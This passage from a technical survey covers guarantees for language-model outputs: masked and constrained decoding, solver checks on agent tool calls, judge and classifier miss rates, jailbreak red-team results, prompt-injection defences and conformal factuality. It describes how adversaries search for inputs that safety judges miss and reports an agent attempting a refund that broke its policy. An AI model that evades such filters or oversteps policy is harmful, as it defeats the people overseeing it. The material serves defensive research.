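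The paper reports times and gives an example of the mask's effect, but does not report how many of the finished programs were safe. In the example, a function begins with `assert(arr)`, which stops execution if the pointer is null. The system then accepts a later access to the array, but it blocks the opening bracket if the assertion is missing. The safety property is weak, since a program that stops with an error counts as safe. C compilers can also remove assertions from the released version of a program, in which case the proof no longer applies to the code that runs. The guarantee does not cover accesses past the end of an array, because the clauses do not fully model memory.

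### Checking an agent's tool calls

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as one that looks up an order or pays a refund. A solver can test each call before it takes effect. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that does this. One of the paper's cases resembles the refund record. A shop's policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but a customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make that payment, although its instructions contained the policy.

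Agent-C keeps a record of all calls so far, including their results, and can look up data such as the payment method of an order. A programmer writes conditions on this record. For example, a condition can require that the agent has confirmed the customer's identity before it opens an order, and that the order belongs to this customer. When the model proposes a call, the system adds it to the record and uses an SMT solver to check whether the conditions still hold. If they don't, the model has to produce a different call. With open-weight models, Agent-C can intervene while the model is writing the call and regenerate a single argument. Providers of closed models don't reveal the probabilities of all tokens, so for these models the system checks whole calls and samples again if a check fails.

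Completability is much less of a problem here. The policy only forbids certain calls, so an agent that has followed it so far can always comply by making no further calls or by passing the case to a person. In the PayPal case, the agent refused the payment and passed the case to a person. Completability matters more when a rule requires a later action. If the agent must send a confirmation after every refund, the system has to make sure before paying that the agent will still be able to send it.

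Kamath and colleagues tested the system on tasks from a shop and an airline. Conformance is the share of runs that followed the policy, and utility is the share of tasks that the agent completed while following it:

| Model | Conformance before | after | Utility before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The design should produce full conformance, since no call goes through without passing the check. The rise in utility is more informative, because a system that blocked everything would also have reached 100% conformance.

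The formal condition can still be weaker than the policy. The refund rule's condition accepts any payment method that matches the order or whose name contains `gift_card`. It doesn't test whether the gift card exists or belongs to the customer, so another person's card would pass unless the payment tool rejects it.

Two related systems from late 2026 use solvers to check tool calls. *MENTOR* (2026) checks the order of the calls with temporal logic, a logic of "before" and "after". It checks their arguments with an SMT solver, because this kind of temporal logic can't express numeric ranges such as a limit of 5000 cents. *Soteria* (2026) has the model write a complete plan and verifies it before the first call. Each tool has a precondition on its arguments and a postcondition that describes its result. The verifier assumes the postconditions of earlier calls and tries to prove the precondition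 of the next one, much as a refinement-type checker does with the arguments and results of functions. It also checks that the plan can't get stuck and that every possible run follows the policy. The proof is static, so it covers branches that depend on results the tools have not yet returned, but it relies on the postconditions being true. If a tool that looks up payments can return an amount in euros when its postcondition specifies cents, the verified plan can still pay the wrong refund.

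## Filtering for properties with no formal definition

The last clause of the refund record, which requires the order record to support the reason, is the only one that no program can evaluate exactly. A person sees at once that the entry "customer reports lamp broken on arrival" supports "The lamp arrived broken." "Truthful" and "harmless" are harder to judge. A reader can judge support from the two texts alone, but whether a sentence is true depends on the world outside them, and whether it is harmless depends on who reads it and what they do next.

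A program can still filter for such properties by using a model in place of the missing predicate. The model may be a classifier trained to sort texts into acceptable and unacceptable, or a judge, which is a general language model prompted with a description of what to accept.

### The type that a judge can establish

The shop would like its program to return values of the type

```
{r : Refund | supports(order, r.reason)}
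```

where Refund already includes the numerical clauses. With a judge in place of `supports`, it gets

```
{r : Refund | judge(order, r.reason) = accept}
```

Every returned value belongs to this second type, for the same reason as with an exact final check. But membership means only that the judge accepted the reason. To convert the second type into the first, a checker would have to prove that `judge(...) = accept` implies `supports(...)`. It can't, because `supports` has no formal definition and the judge's behaviour depends on its weights. `JudgedRefund` is a more accurate name for the second type than `SupportedRefund`, which would hide this gap from everyone who uses the type later.

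A judge that samples its verdict may also accept a reason on one call and reject the same reason on the next. Always taking the most probable token mostly prevents this, but verdicts can still change when the provider replaces the model. The program should therefore store each verdict with the judge version that produced it.

### How many bad outputs get through

Suppose 5% of the model's reasons are bad, and the filter passes 2% of the bad ones and 99% of the good ones. Out of a million outputs:

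| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 bad | 1,000 | 49,000 |
| 950,000 good | 940,500 | 9,500 |

The filter accepts 941,500 outputs, of which 1,000 are bad. That is about 0.11%, or roughly 1,060 per million accepted. In general, if b is the share of bad outputs, m the share of bad ones that pass and g the share of good ones that pass, the bad share among accepted outputs is

$$\frac{b\,m}{b\,m + (1-b)\,g}.$$

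The result depends on the model as much as on the filter. If half the model's outputs were bad, the same filter would let through about 2% instead of 0.11%.

Retries make a bad output more likely to get through when the filter is a judge, but not when it is an exact check. Suppose a customer's order record supports no reason at all, so every reason the model writes is bad. If the judge misses each one independently with probability 2%, a program that tries up to ten times accepts a bad reason in 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of such cases. A lower limit on retries reduces this error rate.

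*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) reports a real example of this calculation. Its classifiers reject a continuation of a text if someone gets injured in the continuation, and an estimated 2.2 in 100,000 of the continuations that the final classifier accepted contained an injury. Few missed injuries appeared in the test data, so the true rate could be substantially higher. The estimate would also be too low if the classifier was more likely to miss injuries after prompts that often lead to them.

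Showing with 95% confidence that a fixed filter has a miss rate below 2% takes at least 149 randomly chosen, labelled bad outputs, even if the filter catches them all. A filter with a 2% miss rate would catch all n bad outputs with probability 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 149. For a miss rate of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

A miss rate of 2% is an average over the bad outputs in a test set, but an adversary can search for the ones that the judge misses. A customer who wants an undeserved refund can try different messages until one leads to a reason that the judge accepts, then reuse and share that message, for which the miss rate is 100%. An exact check doesn't have this weakness, because no bad output passes it.

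An adversary can also raise b, the share of bad outputs before the filter. *BEAVER* (2025) computes bounds on how likely a model is to break a rule after a given prompt. Its privacy test gave each of five models adversarial prompts that might make it reveal email addresses from a leaked collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of these prompts gave a model a more than 10% chance of revealing an address.

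Error rates vary with the inputs even without an adversary. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's classifiers against dangerous weapons information. That version wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard test and 26% in a harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of protection.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report rates for Anthropic's later systems. The newest one flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or one exchange in 2,000, compared with 0.38% for the first version. Testers tried to get the protected model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The table counts the attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of them:

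| Design | Queries | Successful attacks | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| one classifier for question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |

The counts are so small that the difference could easily be luck. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four successful attacks, and testers found two. The rates also don't measure the miss rate m, because the queries include every failed experiment made while developing a working attack. The newest system, which adds a detector that uses the model's internal activations, resisted attacks best. In over 1,700 hours of testing across the project, no tester found an attack that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*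 still acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

Better training may not remove the problem entirely. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that there are harmful prompts and outputs that no efficient filter can reliably detect.

### Certified error rates for a judge

A statistical certificate uses a measured error rate to bound the error rate on future inputs, provided those inputs come from the same source. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau et al., 2026) applies this to judges that block attacks. The operator sets a maximum miss rate, which is the share of attacks the judge fails to block. The system writes many prompts for the judge, tests them on labelled examples, and keeps only those whose miss rate is below the limit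 even after allowing for chance. It then picks the one that lets the most harmless inputs pass. The chosen prompt meets the limit with 90% confidence.

These are the results for GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, on documents that may contain hidden instructions:

| Limit on missed attacks | Missed in the final test | Harmless inputs passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 78% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% |

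The miss rate stayed within the limit wherever the system certified a prompt. But even the strictest limit, 10%, is five times the 2% in the refund calculation, and meeting it meant blocking more than a fifth of harmless inputs. A simpler variant, which writes all its prompts before testing any, produced no prompt that could be certified in 4 of 12 settings.

The certificate covers only single attempts from the tested mix of attacks. Jawad and colleagues also tested an attacker who makes many attempts, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. A prompt from an ordinary optimiser, which only maximises average performance, failed at least once for 80% of the attacks by the fortieth attempt. The prompt certified at 10% failed for at most 7% of them in 100 attempts. This result is encouraging, but the certificate does not guarantee it. A new version of the judge model can also invalidate the certificate.

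*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) shows how to certify a judge on the same examples that trained it, which is useful when labelled data is scarce. Low training error is normally weak evidence of accuracy on new data, because the model may have memorised the labels. The method makes only a tiny change to an existing safety model and counts the bits needed to describe that change. In one case, better compression shortened the description of a change to Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, from 576 bits to 80. A change that fits in 80 bits can't store thousands of labels, so the judge's training error is good evidence about its future errors.

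The proof assumes that the judged model, its system prompt, its sampling settings and the distribution of prompts it receives all stay the same. If the shop rewrites the prompt for refunds, it needs a new certificate. The bound also counts missed cases and false alarms together. When 5% of outputs are bad, a judge that accepts everything has an error rate of only 5%, so a certificate for that rate doesn't show that the filter catches anything. For a rare property, a bound on missed cases, such as the one by Jawad and colleagues, is more informative.

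All these certificates depend on inputs that don't change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests an alarm for such changes on four classifiers. The alarm went off after 91.5% of real shifts and in 5.6% of the comparison streams without a shift. An operator can then recalibrate the filter, but the outputs it accepted before the alarm have already gone out.

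### Removing doubtful claims

A filter can remove parts of a text instead of accepting or rejecting the whole. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split an answer into separate claims, score each one, and delete those below a threshold. One of their scoring methods has the model answer the question five more times and counts how often the claim recurs. If a refund reason reads "The lamp arrived broken, and the courier had left it in the rain", the filter might keep only "The lamp arrived broken".

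A method called conformal prediction sets the threshold using examples that people have labelled. For each example, the program finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. Suppose there are 50 examples and the goal is that 80% of filtered answers contain no false claim. The program sorts the 50 thresholds and takes the 41st smallest. If a new answer comes from the same source as the examples, the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 possible positions in the order. The chance that it is no higher than the 41st threshold is at least 41/51, or 80.4%.

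The proof assumes that the new case and the labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that they would be equally probable in any order, but it assumes nothing about the model or the quality of the scores. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) explains that the guarantee then limits the probability that a filtered answer contains any false claim. The number of labelled examples limits how strong the guarantee can be. With 50 examples, a target above 50/51, or about 98%, is impossible to meet without deleting everything, and a target of 99.9% requires at least 999 examples.

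Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 GPT-4 answers for each of three tasks. For short biographies, the share of answers with no false claims rose from 25–30% to about 80%, and the filter kept around half of the claims. For maths problems, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the filter removed only a tenth of the claims. But the guarantee holds on average over possible sets of examples, not for each set. When they repeated the procedure with different random halves of the data, the share varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points, so a developer who calibrates once for 80% may well get 71%.

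An empty answer contains no false claim and therefore counts as a success. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows how much this matters, for questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered from retrieved documents. The last column follows from the two before it:

| Target | Answers not empty | Of these, fully supported | Empty or fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
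| 80% | 81% | 77% | 81% |
| 85% | 72% | 83% | 88% |
| 90% | 61% | 85% | 91% |
| 95% | 21% | 89% | 98% |

The filter met every target, but at 95% it did so mostly by deleting whole answers, and 11% of the remaining answers still contained an unsupported claim. Although validity rose with the target, the share of all questions with a non-empty, fully supported answer fell from 62% at the lowest target to 19% at the highest.

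Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when exchangeability fails. They set thresholds with labelled GPT-4 answers and applied them to answers from the small model Qwen3-4B. The share of fully true answers could fall below the target, most clearly in maths. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough such false claims to the labelled examples restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty.

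In one of their results, a small entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another, scored claims about as well as or better than much larger language models, using a small fraction of the computation. The shop could use such a model to compare each refund reason with the order record.

Deleting claims one by one can also break an argument. If a text derives the refund from the price and the filter deletes the price, the refund is left unsupported. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method so that the remaining claims are coherent as well as factual.

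### A bound that holds for every prompt

Domain certification gives up on truth and bounds something simpler, the probability of off-topic output, for all prompts including adversarial ones. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, propose an algorithm called VALID that uses two models. The main model L answers the prompt. A small guide model G, trained only on text from the permitted domain, never sees the prompt and only assigns a probability to the answer. VALID accepts an answer y of N tokens if

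$$L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN}\, G(y),$$

where x is the prompt and k sets how strict the test is. If the answer fails, the main model tries again, up to T times in total, and then the system declines to answer.

The proof is short. On each try, the main model produces y with probability L(y | x), and the system returns y only if this probability is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Over T tries, the probability of returning y is therefore at most

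$$T \cdot 2^{kN}\, G(y).$$

The bound doesn't depend on the prompt x, so an attacker can't raise it by changing the prompt. Suppose T = 1, k = 5, and the guide assigns an off-topic answer of 20 tokens a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰. The system then returns this answer with a probability of at most 2¹⁰⁰ · 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If an attack makes the main model almost certain to write this answer, the answer fails the test. For an on-topic answer of the same length with a guide probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, the bound is 2⁴⁰, which is above 1 and so doesn't restrict the answer.

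A test on medical questions used Llama 3 8B as the main model and a guide with 184 million parameters. With a bound of 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic answer in a test set, the system wrongly rejected 15% of on-topic answers. Its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7% with that bound, and to 47.7% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰.

The bound applies to each answer separately. There are countless off-topic answers, and 100,000 of them with a probability of 10⁻⁵ each would have a total probability of 1. Emde and colleagues note that summing the bounds over all forbidden answers is infeasible, so they report the worst case in a finite sample.

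The guide also can't check whether an answer fits the question. In the paper's example, a tax chatbot is allowed to answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often to file a tax report, so it could give the same answer to someone who asks how often to shower. The refund reason has the same problem. "The lamp arrived broken" is an ordinary sentence for a shop, and the guide would accept it even if the customer had bought a chair. Domain certification can keep poems and tax advice out of the reason field, but it can't enforce the clause about the order record.

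*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) tests a closely related rule for a different purpose. The system falls back on a safe model, which has not memorised protected texts, if 64 answers from a "risky" model, which may have, all fail the test. With a certificate of 33 nats (units of the natural logarithm), the system used the safe model for all 500 prompts. At 83 nats, it used the risky model for 26.8% of prompts, but a certificate that large allows an answer to be about 10³⁶ times as probable as under the safe model. This can still meaningfully limit a long text that the safe model would almost never write, but it does not limit a short one.

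### Returning a choice instead of text

A program can avoid some of these filters by asking the model for a more limited output. Agents that read web pages, emails or customer messages face prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in the text. "Contains no injected instruction" is another property with no formal definition. But if the program only needs the model to choose one of eight words, that requirement can be defined formally, and a mask or a final check can enforce it exactly.

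*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) builds agents on this idea. A quarantined model that can't take actions reads the untrusted text, and a privileged model acts without access to that text. The quarantined model may pass on only whole numbers, decimal numbers, Booleans (true or false) and choices from a fixed list. In the paper's shopping agent, it gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for the review's relevance. The privileged model receives only the median of each score and the number of reviews.

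They compared each agent with an unprotected version:

| Agent | Tasks solved, unprotected | protected | Attacks succeeding, unprotected | protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, as long as the program enforces the types. How much the task suffers depends on how much of the text it needs. A meeting time fits into a list of slots, but a bug report loses a great deal when it is reduced to a category, file numbers and line numbers.

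Information theory gives a measure of what an attacker can still send. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so one of eight options carries at most 3. The shop could replace the free-text reason with such a list:

```
reason : broken | wrong_item | missing_item | late
       | charged_twice | cancelled | price_error | other
```

A customer who completely controls the model can choose any of these words but cannot send their own sentence to the model that handles payments. The limit applies to each value, so a hundred such choices could carry 300 bits, which is why Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists. Numbers also need limits, because an unrestricted integer can encode a text of any length. An amount from 1 to 5000 carries at most 12.3 bits.

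The type doesn't guarantee that the model chooses the correct value. If the customer falsely writes that the lamp arrived in pieces, the model may return `broken`, a valid value that leads to an undeserved refund. Even a single bit can cause this if it decides whether to pay the refund. Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from their guarantee. An attacker could still mislead the quarantined model into sending the bug-fixing agent to the wrong file.

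With a fixed list, though, the shop can formalise part of the clause about the order record. The model returns the reason and the number of the entry that supports it, and ordinary code checks that the entry exists and is of the right kind, such as a damage report for `broken`. This check establishes that the shop received a damage report for this order, but a person still has to find out whether the lamp was broken. The explanation in the customer's own words can go into a separate field that staff can read but the privileged model can't. Jacob and colleagues use such fields, called opaque variables, for meeting descriptions.

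## What random sampling leaves unguaranteed

A shop can send a model the same prompt twice and get a refund of 4700 cents the first time and 1500 the second, because the sampler draws every token at random. A static guarantee has to hold for every run. Random sampling doesn't weaken a guarantee of validity, but guaranteeing delivery requires a limit on the output's length, and fidelity is hard to achieve at all.

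### Zero probability and small probability

A type checker's proof doesn't depend on where a value comes from. In the proof about `cap`, x stood for any integer of at least 1, so the result also covers an x that the program picks at random. The sampler's random draws can be treated as another unknown input, and the program is safe if its result satisfies the predicate for every value of that input. A mask achieves this by setting the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity, which makes the token's probability exactly zero, so no sequence of draws can produce it.

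A small probability gives no such guarantee. Suppose training or careful prompting reduces the share of invalid refund records to 0.1%. If errors occur independently, the chance of at least one in n records is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Records | Chance of at least one invalid record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

With an error rate of one in a million, the chance reaches 63% after a million records instead of a thousand.

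Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, explain why training alone can't bring the rate of violations to zero. Suppose a developer wants a model that never writes the token "bad". The developer could sample many texts from the model, delete those that contain "bad", and train the model further on the rest. The model would then write "bad" less often. But it would still give every token a probability above zero, so every text that was possible before the training would remain possible afterwards. The same argument applies to training with rewards or human preferences.

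After such training, a sampler that discards improbable tokens might never draw "bad". To prove that, the developer would have to show that the token ranks low enough to be discarded after every possible prefix, and the weights provide no basis for such a proof. Training is still useful alongside a mask or a final check because it reduces how often they have to intervene.

### When generation finishes

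Refinement types often guarantee only that if a program returns a value, the value is valid. Masked decoding gives the same conditional guarantee, but whether the program ever returns can depend on the random draws.

Dead ends are one obstacle because they force the decoder to backtrack, as *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out. An exact monitor avoids dead ends and can report failure immediately if no valid record exists.

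Output can be endless even with an exact monitor. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, mention masked decoders that keep opening brackets and never complete the output. A mask can cause this. Suppose, for example, that a model writes sums in which each term is either a digit or a bracketed pair of terms, as in `(3+(1+2))`. Whenever a term is due, the model gives an opening bracket a probability of 0.36, a digit 0.24, and the start of an English explanation 0.4. The mask excludes the explanation, so the probabilities of a bracket and a digit rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

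Every bracket replaces one unfinished term with two. If x is the chance that a term is ever complete, then

$$x = 0.4 + 0.6\,x^2,$$

because the model either writes a digit or has to complete two further terms. The smaller solution, x = 2/3, is the right one. A third of all runs therefore never finish, although a valid ending exists at every step.

A decoder can run forever even if it has a positive chance of stopping after each token. If the chance of stopping after the nth token is 1/(n + 1)², the chance of never stopping is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which equals 1/2. The decoder stops with probability 1 if there are a number k and a probability ε > 0 such that, from every prefix it can reach, it finishes within the next k tokens with probability at least ε. The chance that it is still running after n·k tokens is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the average length is at most k/ε tokens.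 For k = 100 and ε = 0.05, that is 2,000 tokens. The bracket example violates this condition because the chance of finishing within k tokens keeps shrinking as unfinished terms accumulate.

A length limit is simpler. In the theory of Parys and colleagues, the model always writes the end token once it reaches a maximum length. This ends every run, but the record may be incomplete. To get a valid record as well, the program can include the limit in the predicate, for example "at most 400 tokens". A prefix then counts as completable only if some valid ending fits into the remaining tokens. An exact monitor always keeps such an ending available, so every run returns a valid record within 400 tokens, whatever the sampler draws. GRID's forced endings are a practical version of this.

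A token limit ensures that generation terminates, by an argument often used for ordinary programs. The checker looks for a whole number that falls with every recursive call and can't drop below zero. In the decoder, that number is the count of remaining tokens. Without a limit, the best available result is that generation finishes with probability one. This is slightly weaker than a static guarantee, because generation could in principle continue forever.

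### The exact next-token rule

Fidelity requires the outputs to follow the conditional distribution, and the rule for choosing each token under that distribution takes only a few lines to derive. For a prefix s, let h(s) be the probability that the model finishes with a valid output if it writes freely from s onwards. The probability that it writes t next and later finishes validly is p(t | s) · h(st), where st is the prefix with t added. Dividing by the total probability of a valid finish gives the probability of t, given that the output will be valid:

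$$p^*(t \mid s) = \frac{p(t \mid s)\, h(st)}{h(s)}.$$

The right weight for a token is therefore the model's probability for that token times the chance that the output will be valid if the token is chosen. A mask depends only on whether this chance is zero, so it treats a token that leads to a valid output once in a million runs the same as one that always does.

Alpay and Senturk illustrate the difference with a language that has only two valid strings, "a" and "ba". After a first "a", their model stops with probability 0.1 and otherwise adds another "a", making the output invalid. After a first "b", it writes "a" with probability 0.01 and then stops, and otherwise writes another "b".

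| First token | Model's probability | Chance of success afterwards | Product | Share of valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 93.75% |
| b | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 6.25% |

Both first tokens can lead to a valid string, so the mask leaves their probabilities at 60% and 40%. After each one, the mask allows only one way to complete the string, so masked decoding returns "ba" 40% of the time instead of 6.25%.

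*AdapTrack* (2025) gives a formula for how masking changes the relative probabilities of complete outputs. For an output x, let K(x) be the product, over all steps, of the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. Masked decoding returns x with probability p(x)/K(x). For "a", K is 1 × 0.1, so the probability is 0.06/0.1 = 0.6. For "ba", K is 1 × 0.01 × 1, so the probability is 0.004/0.01 = 0.4. Masking multiplies an output's probability by 1/K(x), so the outputs that gain most are those where the mask excluded the most probability along the way.

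Masked decoding can make one valid refund amount much more likely than it is under the model's distribution conditioned on validity. Suppose the model writes an amount of 6200 with probability 0.9, 4700 with probability 0.099 and 620 with probability 0.001, and only 4700 and 620 are valid. Masked decoding starts with a 6 in 90.1% of runs and then has to stop at 620. Under the conditional distribution, 620 would come back only 1% of the time and 4700 the other 99%.

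The exact rule also preserves the account number's error detection, which a mask destroys. Suppose the model copies 12345674 correctly with probability 0.96, writes 12348674 with probability 0.0399, and writes 12348678 with probability 0.0001. A mask for the Luhn clause turns both miscopied versions into 12348678, which passes the check, so 4% of refunds go to the wrong account, compared with about 0.01% under the conditional distribution.

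### How large the distortion can get

Alpay and Senturk prove that masking follows the exact rule at a given prefix if and only if every allowed token has the same chance of success. When the chances differ, the bound depends on the ratio Γ between the largest and the smallest. They measure the distortion by the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities, which is zero only if the distributions are identical. For a single token,

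$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*) \le \log \Gamma,$$

where q is the masked distribution. The proof uses the fact that q and p* differ only by the factor h and a rescaling, so the logarithm of their ratio can't exceed the logarithm of Γ.

In the example, Γ is 0.1/0.01 = 10. The bound on the divergence is 2.30, and the actual divergence is 0.47. A second bound says that the total variation distance is at most √(½ log Γ). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Here the second bound is 1.07, which is uninformative because the distance cannot exceed 1, and the actual distance is 0.34. The second bound is informative only when Γ is below about 7.4.

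Both bounds can be far too pessimistic, since a single token with a tiny chance of success makes Γ huge even if the model almost never picks it. Divergences also add up over the length of the output. With Γ = 1.1 at every step, the bound for 100 tokens is 9.5, so it allows a large distortion of a long text even when the spread at each step is small.

A program usually can't calculate Γ or apply the exact rule, because h is unknown. *GrammarRL* (2026) notes that the exact rule needs the total probability of all valid continuations. The eight-state automaton for the amount doesn't provide h, which depends on the model's weights as well as the predicate. For a short list such as the eight refund reasons, a program can score every option and sample from the results, as long as nothing later in the record can fail, but this is infeasible for long texts.

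Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, no fast program can compute exact next-token probabilities under the conditional distribution in general. P ≠ NP is the standard conjecture that some problems have easily checked solutions but no fast algorithm. In the proof, a model writes such a problem and then a proposed solution, and the predicate accepts only correct solutions. For the subset-sum problem, for example, the model would write a list of prices and a total, then a selection of the prices. Under the conditional distribution, a list and total have a probability above zero only if some selection adds up to the total. A fast program for the exact next-token probabilities could therefore decide the subset-sum problem.

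### Sampling from the conditional distribution

Exact sampling is still possible without knowing h. Rejection sampling, which is a final check with fresh retries, returns each valid output with a probability proportional to the model's own. In the example, it accepts 6.4% of the draws and needs about 16 tries per value on average. Limiting the number of tries doesn't distort the results, because it scales down the probability of every valid output by the same factor, but 35% of requests would still have no value after 16 tries.

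Rejection sampling needs very many attempts when valid values are rare. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B for test files for the database SQLite, and only 2 of 500 outputs fitted the grammar.

CARS, a method by Parys and colleagues, reduces the number of attempts that rejection needs by storing invalid prefixes in a tree and removing their probability from later draws. It also applies the mask at every point the output has passed through, so one attempt can rule out thousands of tokens. Suppose the first attempt in the example starts with "aa". CARS removes that prefix, which has a probability of 0.54, and the acceptance rate rises from 6.4% to 0.064/0.46, or about 14%. If the next attempt starts with "bb", CARS removes another 0.396. Only the two valid strings remain, so every later draw is valid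 and has exactly a 6.25% chance of starting with "b". Even the first accepted value follows the conditional distribution exactly, because CARS rejects every invalid output and removes only prefixes that can't lead to a valid one.

Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from invalid prefixes in a similar way but never rejects an output. It starts with an estimate that every allowed token always leads to success, samples under the mask, and lowers its estimates according to how much probability the mask removes. The estimates become exact in the limit but can be badly wrong before then. After a first output of "a", the estimated success rate is correctly 10% for "a" but still 100% for "b". The method then picks "b" with probability 0.4/0.46, or 87%, which is even further from 6.25% than under plain masking. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues saw the same effect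 with the SQLite files, where 100 samples from this method were further from the conditional distribution than masked samples were.

Their own method uses a Markov chain, a sequence of random steps in which each step depends only on the current output. It starts from a masked output x and generates a candidate y under the mask, either from scratch or by rewriting the end of x. If the method always starts from scratch, it replaces x by y with probability

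$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{K(y)}{K(x)}\right),$$

where K is the product from the formula in *AdapTrack*. A move from "ba" to "a" always goes through, whereas a move from "a" to "ba" goes through 10% of the time. This reduces the excess of "ba" with every step. All the outputs are valid, and their distribution converges to the conditional one. The program doesn't need to know the total probability of valid outputs, because it cancels out of the ratio.

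Sequential Monte Carlo instead runs several copies of the output in parallel. After each token, it multiplies a copy's weight by the total probability of the allowed tokens. Occasionally, it drops copies with low weights and duplicates those with high ones. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, illustrate the benefit with a rule that no word may have more than five letters. A sentence that has reached "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" has not broken the rule, but the model can no longer write "mortgage", and every allowed continuation is improbable. The copy's weight drops sharply, and a duplicate of another copy replaces it. Each valid output has the correct weight on average, and the distribution of returned outputs approaches the conditional distribution as the number of copies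 grows.

For the strings "a" and "ba", these methods compare as follows:

| Method | Chance of returning "ba" | Average number of outputs generated |
|---|---|---|
| Mask only | 40% | 1 |
| Rejection | 6.25% | 15.6 |
| CARS | 6.25% | 2.8 for the first value, later 1 |
| Markov chain, three steps from scratch | 7.8% | 4 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, five copies | 9.0% | 5 |

### What the samplers cost in practice

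Parys and colleagues counted how many outputs Llama-3.1-8B had to generate for SQL queries and molecules. For XML test files, they stopped after 2,000 outputs:

| Task | Valid outputs wanted | Rejection | CARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | 1,034 | 2,126 | 1,146 |
| Molecules | 100 | 793 | 183 |
| XML test files | 100 | more than 2,000 | 440 |

CARS works best when many invalid outputs share a beginning. If only the twentieth token can break a rule, each failure lets CARS exclude only the invalid continuations of one 19-token text. Those continuations have very little probability, and the next attempt will probably fail after a different text. For one set of SQLite test files, no exact sampler got 100 valid outputs from the Qwen models within 2,000 attempts. The probabilities CARS records also apply to only one prompt. A shop sends a new prompt for every customer, so CARS would start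 with no recorded probabilities each time and help only with retries for the same customer.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that after ten steps from scratch, the Markov chain had a KL divergence about five times lower than masking. They also used the outputs for fuzzing, in which a tool mutates test files to reach as many parts of a program as possible. With files from the best variant of the chain, the fuzzer reached 33.7% of SQLite's branches, compared with 28.3% with files generated by masking. That variant was not the one closest to the conditional distribution, so closeness is at most a rough guide to usefulness for fuzzing. As Parys and colleagues point out, there is no way to tell from the chain whether it has run long enough, and early outputs may be badly biased.

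Masking can also be slow when the constraint is ordinary code, because every token must be tested at every step and a model's vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens. Lipkin and colleagues' sampler instead draws tokens until one passes, without redrawing any that failed. It uses the failures to estimate the total probability of the allowed tokens, and these estimates are right on average, which is enough for sequential Monte Carlo. The sampler usually needed only two or three tests per step, and in a pattern-matching task it cut generation time from 6.9 seconds to 0.13.

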